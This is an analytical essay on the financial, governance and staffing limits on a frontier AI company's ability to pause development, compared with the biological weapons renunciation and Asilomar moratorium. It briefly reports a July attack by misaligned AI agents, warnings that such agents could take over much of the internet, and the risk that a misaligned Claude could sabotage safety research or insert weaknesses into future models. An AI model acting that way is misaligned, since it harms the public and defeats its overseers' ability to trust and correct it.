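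Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, since it came before any accident with the model in question. But the July attack also influenced Amodei, who gave it in his September essay as one of two reasons for slowing down, along with AI's growing role in its own development. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. It is better for a company to learn from a competitor's accident than to wait for its own, but it can do so only if the competitor discloses what happened.

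A leader following the lead-then-slow strategy can't rely on accidents to decide when to slow down, because slowing down after a catastrophic one would be too late. Amodei warned that a group of agents as badly aligned as those in July, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. The August response to Astra was closer to what the strategy needs, because OpenAI acted partly on tests of what the model might be able to do.

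Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic's waiting period should be easier to judge than its pretraining delay. When the company next finishes a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will have to work without it for two weeks, perhaps while OpenAI is already using an equally good one.

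## How do revenue, investors and staff affect a leader's freedom to pause?

Anthropic has enough money for a much longer delay than the six weeks it announced in November 2026, and its founders have enough votes to protect a longer one from unhappy shareholders. But a long pause is harder because the company needs fast-growing sales to pay for the computing power it has agreed to buy, and because it relies on staff who could go to a rival. OpenAI's board used its legal power to remove the chief executive in 2023, but had to take him back within five days because most of the staff threatened to leave.

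### Sales and computing bills

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. But quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because customers disliked several of that year's Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although summer is also said to be a slow season. If he is right, falling behind can reduce a company's sales growth within months.

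*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of these customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, less than it took in that quarter.

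Anthropic has made much firmer promises to its own suppliers. By the time of its November filing, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments. At the third quarter's rate, $895 billion is thirteen years of sales. The payments are spread over about two decades, but Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them.

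### What six weeks or six months would cost

A company that delays its next model can keep selling the ones it has, so it mostly loses growth. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion every quarter, as it did between the second quarter and the third, the company would take in about $122 billion in the year from October 2026 without a delay. Suppose a delay stops all growth while it lasts, and growth then resumes at the old speed without catching up.

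After a six-week delay, revenue would be $2.5 billion a quarter lower than it would have been, and it would stay that far behind. Over a year that adds up to about $9 billion, or 8% of sales. A six-month delay would leave revenue $10.8 billion a quarter behind and cost about $32 billion, or 27%. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Effect of the delay on revenue | Six weeks | Six months |
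|---|---|---|
| Half the growth stops | $5 billion | $16 billion |
| All the growth stops | $9 billion | $32 billion |
| All the growth stops, and sales also fall by 10% of their starting level per quarter | $13 billion | $44 billion |
| All the growth stops, and would otherwise have continued at 47% a quarter | $31 billion | $91 billion |

The figure in the last row is probably too high, because Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline. The first row is probably closest for the delay Anthropic announced in November, because the company can still improve its existing models.

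Anthropic could pay any of these amounts. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In November, it received another $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26 billion from a private one, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The total is almost $250 billion, more than five times the cost of a six-month delay in which sales also fall. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because the computing bills would continue and customers would have time to move to better models.

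OpenAI had less room to pause. It took in $13.1 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. At that rate, it would have needed more than $10 billion from investors or savings to get through six months, even if it lost no sales. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that close to half of OpenAI's costs that year were payments to Microsoft, which is also an investor in the company.

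### Why waiting is expensive

AI models lose their commercial value quickly. A developer can charge a high price while its model is clearly the best, but has to cut the price or release something better once a rival catches up. Delaying a release uses up the weeks in which the model faces the least competition. On Raschka's index, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Claude Fable 5.1's level 64 days after Fable 5.1 did. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 six weeks later and Kimi had come out on the same day, the lead over open-weight models would have lasted about three weeks. Anthropic would have lost less than two-thirds of the model's profits, because customers don't all switch as soon as a rival model has the same score.

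A leader that waits keeps its lead if rivals wait too, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer common rules. OpenAI's own delays in the autumn of 2026 therefore meant that Anthropic lost less by delaying.

Falling prices hurt a company more when its costs are fixed. Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. If it had to halve its prices and customers bought no more than before, most of that margin would disappear. In the filing, the company warns investors that it may have to cut prices.

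An AI company saves relatively little money when it stops training. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $370 million a week. If it had stopped all that work for six weeks and left the machines idle, it would still have paid about $2.2 billion for them. In practice it could use many of the machines for safety research or to serve customers, so less of that money would be wasted. Because the bills are due whether or not the company pauses, they add less to the cost of a pause than to the pressure to keep sales growing.

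Anthropic could cut some of its spending during a pause. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which it could let expire. But this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and it was one of the main reasons the company went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A company that wants to be free to slow down later therefore has to pay more for computing power now. Anthropic has mostly chosen the cheaper long contracts, which suit a company that expects to keep growing better than one that expects to stop.

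### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned investors in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company shared this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If Claude were misaligned, it could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

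A company is liable for what it tells investors about its risks in a prospectus, so these warnings have legal weight. They also protect the company, because shareholders who lose money in a disaster will find it harder to argue that they weren't warned. The State of AI points out that Anthropic had talked about extinction for years before this with few consequences for itself, and that doing so had set it apart from its competitors.

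The filing did less to prepare investors for a long pause. Mowshowitz reads it as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. If he is right, stopping this recursive self-improvement for a year would mean giving up the main thing investors had paid for.

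Investors had other warnings. Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft filing on 1 June 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that three days later the company's research institute recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Amodei's first essay on pacing came out in September. Anyone who bought shares in November could have known that Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, though they had less reason to expect the company to slow down alone.

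Shareholders have a selfish reason to favour some caution, since an accident could destroy the company. But they can lose only what they paid for their shares, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Shareholders who cared only about money would therefore want less caution than the public would.

### Who can order a pause at Anthropic?

Company law is a weak obstacle to pausing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Its declared purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors can therefore lawfully choose a safer plan that earns less.

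Anthropic is registered in Delaware as a public benefit corporation. Courts there accept a decision to pause if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and did not choose something no sensible person would approve. Even an ordinary company's directors could probably defend a six-week delay, because an accident might cost shareholders more. Public benefit status matters more for a long pause whose costs shareholders would never recover. It allows directors to choose such a pause but doesn't require them to, and the public can't sue to force one.

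Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who controls the company:

| Group | Votes | Financial stake in these shares |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the general vote, including for the other directors | None |
| Employees, through special shares | Limited matters only | None |
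| Public shareholders | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| Strategic partners with non-voting shares | Almost none | Yes |

The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In principle they could appoint directors who favour a pause, and those directors could replace a chief executive who refused. But Mowshowitz calculated that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, so it may have neither the expertise nor the inclination to force a pause on Amodei. It is better placed to support a pause that Amodei already wants.

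Shareholders can't easily stop him either. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that Anthropic warned them they may have difficulty replacing its directors and managers. The founders therefore have a great deal of freedom to decide whether to slow down. Most of the company's protection against investor pressure depends on the judgement of seven people, who presumably also own a lot of ordinary shares.

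### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offering price of $83. The founders received their special share just before the sale was completed, so the public never had a chance to control the company. The listing gave Anthropic money it could use to survive a pause. It also gave the company thousands of new owners who can sell at any time, and a share price that changes daily.

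A low share price reduces what a company can raise by selling more shares, and it makes employees poorer if they are paid partly in stock. It doesn't directly take away money the company raised from earlier sales. Staff at Anthropic can now check what their shares are worth after every announcement, whereas before the listing they found out every few months, when the company raised money or arranged a sale.

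Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies, which bought the $26 billion of non-voting shares, also have an interest in Anthropic's growth. They sell cloud computing, chips or parts for them, so they could lose money as both shareholders and suppliers if Anthropic stopped growing. Anthropic has committed to buy about $121 billion of cloud services from Google alone. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might gain customers from a pause that lowered the value of its Anthropic shares.

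As a public company, Anthropic must also report its results every quarter and must not mislead investors about important matters. This makes it riskier to pass off a failed training run as a safety delay. Public reporting could also help rivals hold back, since in Fudenberg and Koh's models they do so only if they can see each other holding back. But quarterly reports won't show what a company's researchers recently did with an unreleased model.

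### OpenAI's two structures

OpenAI once seemed to have a stronger protection against investors. A non-profit controlled the business, and most of its directors had no financial stake in it. Salib explains that their main duty was to ensure safe AGI. They could dismiss the chief executive or declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, after which Microsoft and other partners would have no right to use further technology.

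OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee at the foundation can order precautions, including halting a model's release.

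Formally, that committee has a more specific power to stop a dangerous product than Anthropic's trust has. But, as with Claude Mythos Preview, halting a release may do little to slow research. The foundation also owns a large part of the company, and that stake could lose value if the foundation ordered a pause. Because the stake is meant to fund charitable work, even well-meaning directors have a reason to keep its value high.

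### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Greg Brockman, who lost his position as board chairman, resigned the same day.

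OpenAI's leaders and investors spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

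One of the signatories was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it. By the following Wednesday, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back under a new board. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Salib wrote that the board's safety-focused members were the ones who ultimately lost their positions.

Money probably played some part, because employees had been about to sell shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer mattered at least as much, because without it the staff would have been threatening to leave for many different employers, or for none. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so a team that moved there could have resumed much of its work. The directors could legally have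 kept control of OpenAI, but the company might have had hardly any staff left.

The letter also accused the directors of telling managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true for a non-profit founded to make AI safe, but it was unlikely to persuade people who had spent years building the company.

The episode is limited evidence of how staff would react to a pause, because nobody had asked them to stop training models. Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Many staff may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board wouldn't explain itself. They might have accepted a six-month delay if Altman had proposed and justified it. Altman supported OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026, and neither set off a comparable revolt.

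The crisis shows how much a board's power depends on whether staff can go elsewhere. If a leader stops capability research alone, its best engineers can continue their work at a competitor, which they mostly couldn't do if all the leading companies stopped together. A leader that wants to pause alone would need to persuade its staff beforehand, or give them other work they think is worth doing.

### Staff who want more caution

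Staff can also push a leader to slow down. In September 2026, two days after OpenAI's chief scientist warned about continuing at full speed, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Axios quotes him as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought they were racing towards a self-improving superintelligence that would be difficult or impossible to control. In November he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

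Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic at least tolerates public disagreement from a senior safety researcher, but it continued to build more capable models.

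Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. This supports Amodei's frequent claim that taking safety seriously helps a company recruit. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that Anthropic's interpretability research attracted people, and that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Other companies would then have to improve their safety research to compete for staff.

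A company can also lose staff if it doesn't live up to that reputation. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Someone who had joined only for the salary would have had less reason to resign. Anthropic may therefore face more pressure from its own employees than a company that never promised caution, which would make it easier for its leaders to pause.

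Staff pressure to slow down has so far been much weaker than the threat OpenAI's board faced. When a few safety researchers resign one at a time, the company can replace them, and the people who remain may be more comfortable with its plans. Salib took the departures of safety staff from OpenAI in 2024 as a sign that they had lost hope of changing the company, since they were leaving what was arguably the best place to work on the problem. A threat by hundreds of capability researchers to stop work unless the company slowed down would be far harder to ignore, but nobody has organised one. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter did not threaten to leave.

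According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A company whose engineers cared only about building the strongest model would probably have found this harder.

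### What the share price can show

When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, its shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9% at $106.45. This suggests that investors don't always punish companies for making sacrifices for safety.

The rise is good evidence that the announcement didn't frighten investors, but poor evidence that they liked the delay. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed new laws and described the company's security work. Investors may have thought that regulation would hurt smaller competitors more, or that the delay made a disastrous accident less likely. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Five days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors who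 believed the rumours might have bought the shares because such a breakthrough suggested that Anthropic's unreleased models were very powerful.

To separate these causes, economists usually compare a share's movement with the rest of the market and with its own normal ups and downs. Anthropic had been listed for only seven trading days, including that one, which is too few to establish what is normal. The expected cost of the delay was also too small to detect on a day when the price moved by 16%. If six weeks of delay cost the company $9 billion in sales, that would be about 1% of the $965 billion at which private investors had valued it in May.

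A share price also reflects only the delay that investors expect. Investors had reason to think this delay would be short, and OpenAI had been held up that autumn too. A six-month pause while OpenAI kept going would be a much harder test. The founders could order one even if the share price fell by half, but they would then have to retain staff whose own shares had lost half their value.

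## When leaders in biology held back, what made it possible?

Leaders in biology held back from technologies that seemed dangerous long before AI companies did. In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons, and in 1974 leading molecular biologists postponed some of the most promising new experiments in their field. Competing biologists joined the pause, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme. Both decisions were easier than a long slowdown would be for an AI company, because the leaders had other ways to get most of what they wanted and hadn't yet built businesses on what they gave up.

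### What the United States gave up

By the late 1960s, after 25 years of work, the US Army could fill bombs and spray tanks with seven biological agents. *Biological warfare*, by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, lists them as two lethal bacteria, three microbes that make people too ill to fight, and two toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. The programme was still small by military standards. Wampler's (2001) *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* reports that it spent about $20 million a year on research and that its stockpile included only 220 pounds of anthrax.

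Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programme during the Vietnam War. National Security Council staff summarised the findings in October. The review found that biological weapons were hard to control and their effects hard to predict. They were also a poor means of retaliation, because the United States would need time to detect an attack and strike back, and the enemy would then take time to fall ill. They would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, opposed keeping lethal biological weapons.

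The weapons were also cheap, and the council's staff thought almost any industrial nation could make them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, studies of the weapons' high risk and limited use. Meselson argued that a country with nuclear weapons had nothing to gain by showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon that could kill as many people as a nuclear one.

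He had good reason to worry. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, found that the Soviet Union learned to spread germs through the air partly from two books by a scientist in the wartime American programme. It also apparently copied details of American bomblets from reports the US military had carelessly published. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work the Americans had begun before 1969.

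On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all use of biological weapons and limit its research on them to defence, a policy recorded in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, including any that chemists might later learn to make without living cells.

Nixon kept chemical weapons, however, so that the United States could retaliate if an enemy used them first. American officials saw some use for them on a European battlefield, and they believed that Soviet forces there were better equipped for chemical war than American forces. So the United States gave up biological weapons, in which it was probably ahead, and kept chemical weapons, in which it thought it was behind. That fits the idea that countries find it easier to hold back when they are ahead. But officials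 justified the choice by how useful the weapons were, and they hardly knew whether the United States was ahead in biological weapons, because their intelligence on other countries' programmes was "necessarily very limited".

The United States gave up very little with the decision. The Defense Department planned to halve its research budget to $10 million a year, and the government began turning laboratories at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, over to cancer research. Nixon also expected to gain politically. His chief of staff wrote in his diary that the president thought the decision gave "our house liberals something to think about".

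Not all of the government obeyed him. A Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the CIA had secretly kept toxins and biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler notes that the stock was small but could have sickened or killed millions of people. A president couldn't be sure that his own agencies had stopped, and foreign governments had even less reason to be sure.

### A treaty without inspections

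Britain proposed an international ban on biological weapons in 1969. American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of inspections. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

By then the Soviet Union was already cheating. According to Leitenberg, its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The programme eventually had 40–50 research and production sites, and its factories could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it "by far the largest and most sophisticated such program ever undertaken".

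Western governments got their first detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, without success. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but three of its military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

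American restraint probably didn't cause the expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) attributes it largely to the Soviet Union's weakness in biology. For decades Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to catch up with the West in genetic engineering and saw that he could get it by promising weapons. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

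Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry thought, as Nixon's advisers did, that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. The American decision may have strengthened their case. But General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet programme, wanted to keep it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably won over the doubters by claiming that the United States had moved its weapons work into companies and universities. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists much the same thing.

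The United States tried to show that it had stopped. It let journalists watch the destruction of its stockpile, and in August 1972 four Soviet officials visited its former laboratories. Their leader complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. The visit could hardly have settled the matter, because the officials couldn't learn from an empty building at Fort Detrick whether work continued elsewhere. Nixon's order also allowed research into offensive uses of biological agents if defenders needed it, so even a laboratory doing only defensive work could look suspicious. AI companies have a similar problem when they try to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable.

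American intelligence services made Soviet distrust worse. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme, thought such stories might have led to the huge growth of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the stories had not affected the decision to break the treaty. Both could be right, since leaders who had already decided to break the treaty might still have made more anthrax because of the stories.

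The Soviet case is strong evidence that a leader can't count on a rival to follow its example, even if the rival signs a treaty. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, each side must be able to see that the other has slowed down, and neither government could see that in this case. But the United States could give up biological weapons without relying on the Soviet Union to comply, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Soviet biological weapons threatened Europe and China but couldn't reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. An AI company that stops improving its models has no comparable protection against a rival that secretly continues.

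### The biologists' seven-month pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which often lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Some researchers feared that they might accidentally create new pathogens (Michigan Public, 2025). Objections from colleagues had already led Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to postpone an experiment in which *E. coli* would carry DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents.

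In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first would give bacteria toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not to defer, experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, because the animal DNA might carry hidden virus genes.

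The letter's eleven signers acknowledged that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

Several of the signers were ahead in the field. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had helped develop the technique, and Ronald Davis and David Hogness had used it on fruit fly DNA. But their lead can't have been long, because several groups were already planning to use the technique on DNA from other viruses, animals and bacteria. If only the signers had stopped, one of those groups could have made the discoveries instead. So they asked everyone to stop, which would leave each laboratory's position roughly unchanged.

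Some scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* reported finding no similar attempt at self-policing since 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that might help Germany. That request failed at first because a leading French laboratory went on publishing.

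Nobody inspected laboratories during the 1974 pause. Academic biologists needed inspectors less than governments did, because scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have had to reveal it to gain much from the experiment. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a training method or model that it keeps secret.

### What the biologists did with the time

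The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work should resume under safety rules. In Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers set out four levels of containment and matched each to the estimated risk of an experiment:

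| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, and no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could put germs into the air |
| Moderate | Copying unidentified pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, and bacteria that survive poorly outside it |
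| High | Making a very dangerous human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers, treated waste, and thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

Scientists would continue to defer the most dangerous work, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The most useful idea to come out of the meeting was to breed bacteria and viruses that would barely survive outside a laboratory, and to use them for the same research. Biologists expected these to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and promised to give them to any interested researcher. A laboratory that adopted the weakened bacteria would lose little scientifically, and it would gain no advantage by refusing to share them, because its competitors could have the same ones.

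They learned much less about how dangerous the experiments were. Berg and colleagues wrote that evaluating the hazards had "proved to be extremely difficult". Scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter. But at Asilomar he heckled, saying that scientists couldn't even measure the risks, and he thought everyone should get on with their experiments (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

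The seven months gave biologists time to agree on rules and think of a safer method, but not to settle whether the danger was real. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that researchers would have had little to study. Biologists also had little to study but still found a use for the time, partly because they had requested a meeting along with the pause. The 1974 letter proposed holding it early the following year, so everyone who stopped could expect a decision within months.

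In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar rules. Laboratories had to follow them to keep their NIH money. Over the next several years, as experiments produced no evidence of the feared harm, the NIH relaxed the rules in stages and exempted most of the work.

The Asilomar statement had called for protection to be strictest at first and to change as scientists learned more. The NIH loosened its rules because the danger looked smaller. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause because it couldn't show that its models' risk was low and didn't expect its competitors to stop.

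### Who and what Asilomar left out

People now invoke Asilomar in debates about many other technologies, and on its fiftieth anniversary in 2025 one person told Michigan Public that it had become "this mythical sort of event". The scientists there reached agreement partly because they had few issues to settle and were very alike. Cobb writes that few women took part, that nearly everyone was white, and that nobody came from China or the Global South. Journalists attended, as did scientists from several large companies.

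The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), pointed out that the organisers excluded questions about altering human genes and about deliberate misuse. He said the meeting was about "the means, not the ends". A pause to improve laboratory safety couldn't settle whether people should use the technology at all.

The participants also didn't discuss biological weapons, because the new convention seemed to have dealt with them. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in the secret weapons programme. The claim that everyone observed the moratorium can therefore apply only to research that other scientists could see. The leaders' published work may also have helped the weapons scientists. Zilinskas quotes a prominent Soviet biologist who wrote that the experiments of Berg, Cohen and Boyer marked the start of a new era. The Soviet programme later used genetic engineering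 to develop more effective weapons.

Money was also beginning to matter. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied to patent an important genetic engineering technique developed by Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed his letter. Cobb thinks if the news had come out before or during the meeting, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. In April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines, Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

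Some people now doubt that self-regulation succeeded. *Taking responsibility*, an essay written for the anniversary, argues that letting scientists govern themselves may win them public acquiescence and autonomy in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust. That is a fair warning to AI companies, which have written most of their own safety rules. But it doesn't show that biologists should have waited for legislators in 1974, when no law covered the experiments. Berg's group published its request for a pause about three months after meeting to discuss the problem.

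The organisers of the anniversary meeting tried to include people the first one had left out. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that more than 300 people came, over twice as many as in 1975, including regulators, social scientists, artists and a group of 60 younger participants. They discussed topics ranging from biological weapons to who should own biotechnology, and published 27 appeals, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those attending. Participants settled for setting out the arguments for and against reviving extinct animals.

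A small group with a narrow question can agree much faster, but it may leave out people who would bear the risks. That speed is a reason for AI companies to start with a limited measure, such as a waiting period, which the few companies at the frontier could discuss without first agreeing on what AI is for.

### Why an AI company would find it harder

Only a few groups can do the most advanced work in AI, an advantage AI companies share with the biologists of 1974. Frontier AI may be even more concentrated, because a laboratory could start recombinant DNA research without billions of dollars' worth of computers.

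The biologists also shared a funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Berg's letter asked its director to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. Once the NIH had adopted rules, a scientist who ignored them risked losing a grant. No funder has that kind of power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft and Nvidia come closest, but they earn more when AI companies grow.

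Another reason the biologists accepted rules, Cobb writes, was that they expected federal regulation to be harsher. American AI companies had less reason to fear regulation in late 2026, after the treasury secretary had ruled out a pause and the president had said he would not put on the brakes.

The biologists gave up only part of their research and could do plenty of other work in the meantime. Their pause resembles Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining in that respect, so neither example is much evidence about whether people would stop an entire line of research for years.

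Commercial pressure is the greatest difference between biology and AI. The biologists mostly risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that pauses for long could lose customers whose money it needs to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The United States had worked on biological weapons for 25 years when Nixon gave them up, but nobody's income depended on selling them to the public.

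### Mirror life

Biologists have recently tried to hold back at a much earlier stage. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the mirror-image molecules. Mirror life would be an organism, such as a bacterium, built entirely from them. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance.

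In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards mirror cells. The group thought that building one was probably at least a decade away.

The conditions for restraint are better for mirror organisms than they were for recombinant DNA in 1974. No company sells mirror organisms, and the few laboratories with the necessary skills depend largely on public or charitable funders. Researchers can instead make individual mirror molecules for use as medicines, which don't reproduce. Several of the scientists who gave up the goal of making mirror organisms were among those best placed to reach it, but nobody was close, so they lost little by stopping.

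It is too early to say whether everyone will follow them. A government or laboratory could continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did, and a decade is plenty of time. At the 2025 Asilomar meeting, participants were still discussing whether to ban such research or find a responsible way to do it, and how to enforce any rules.

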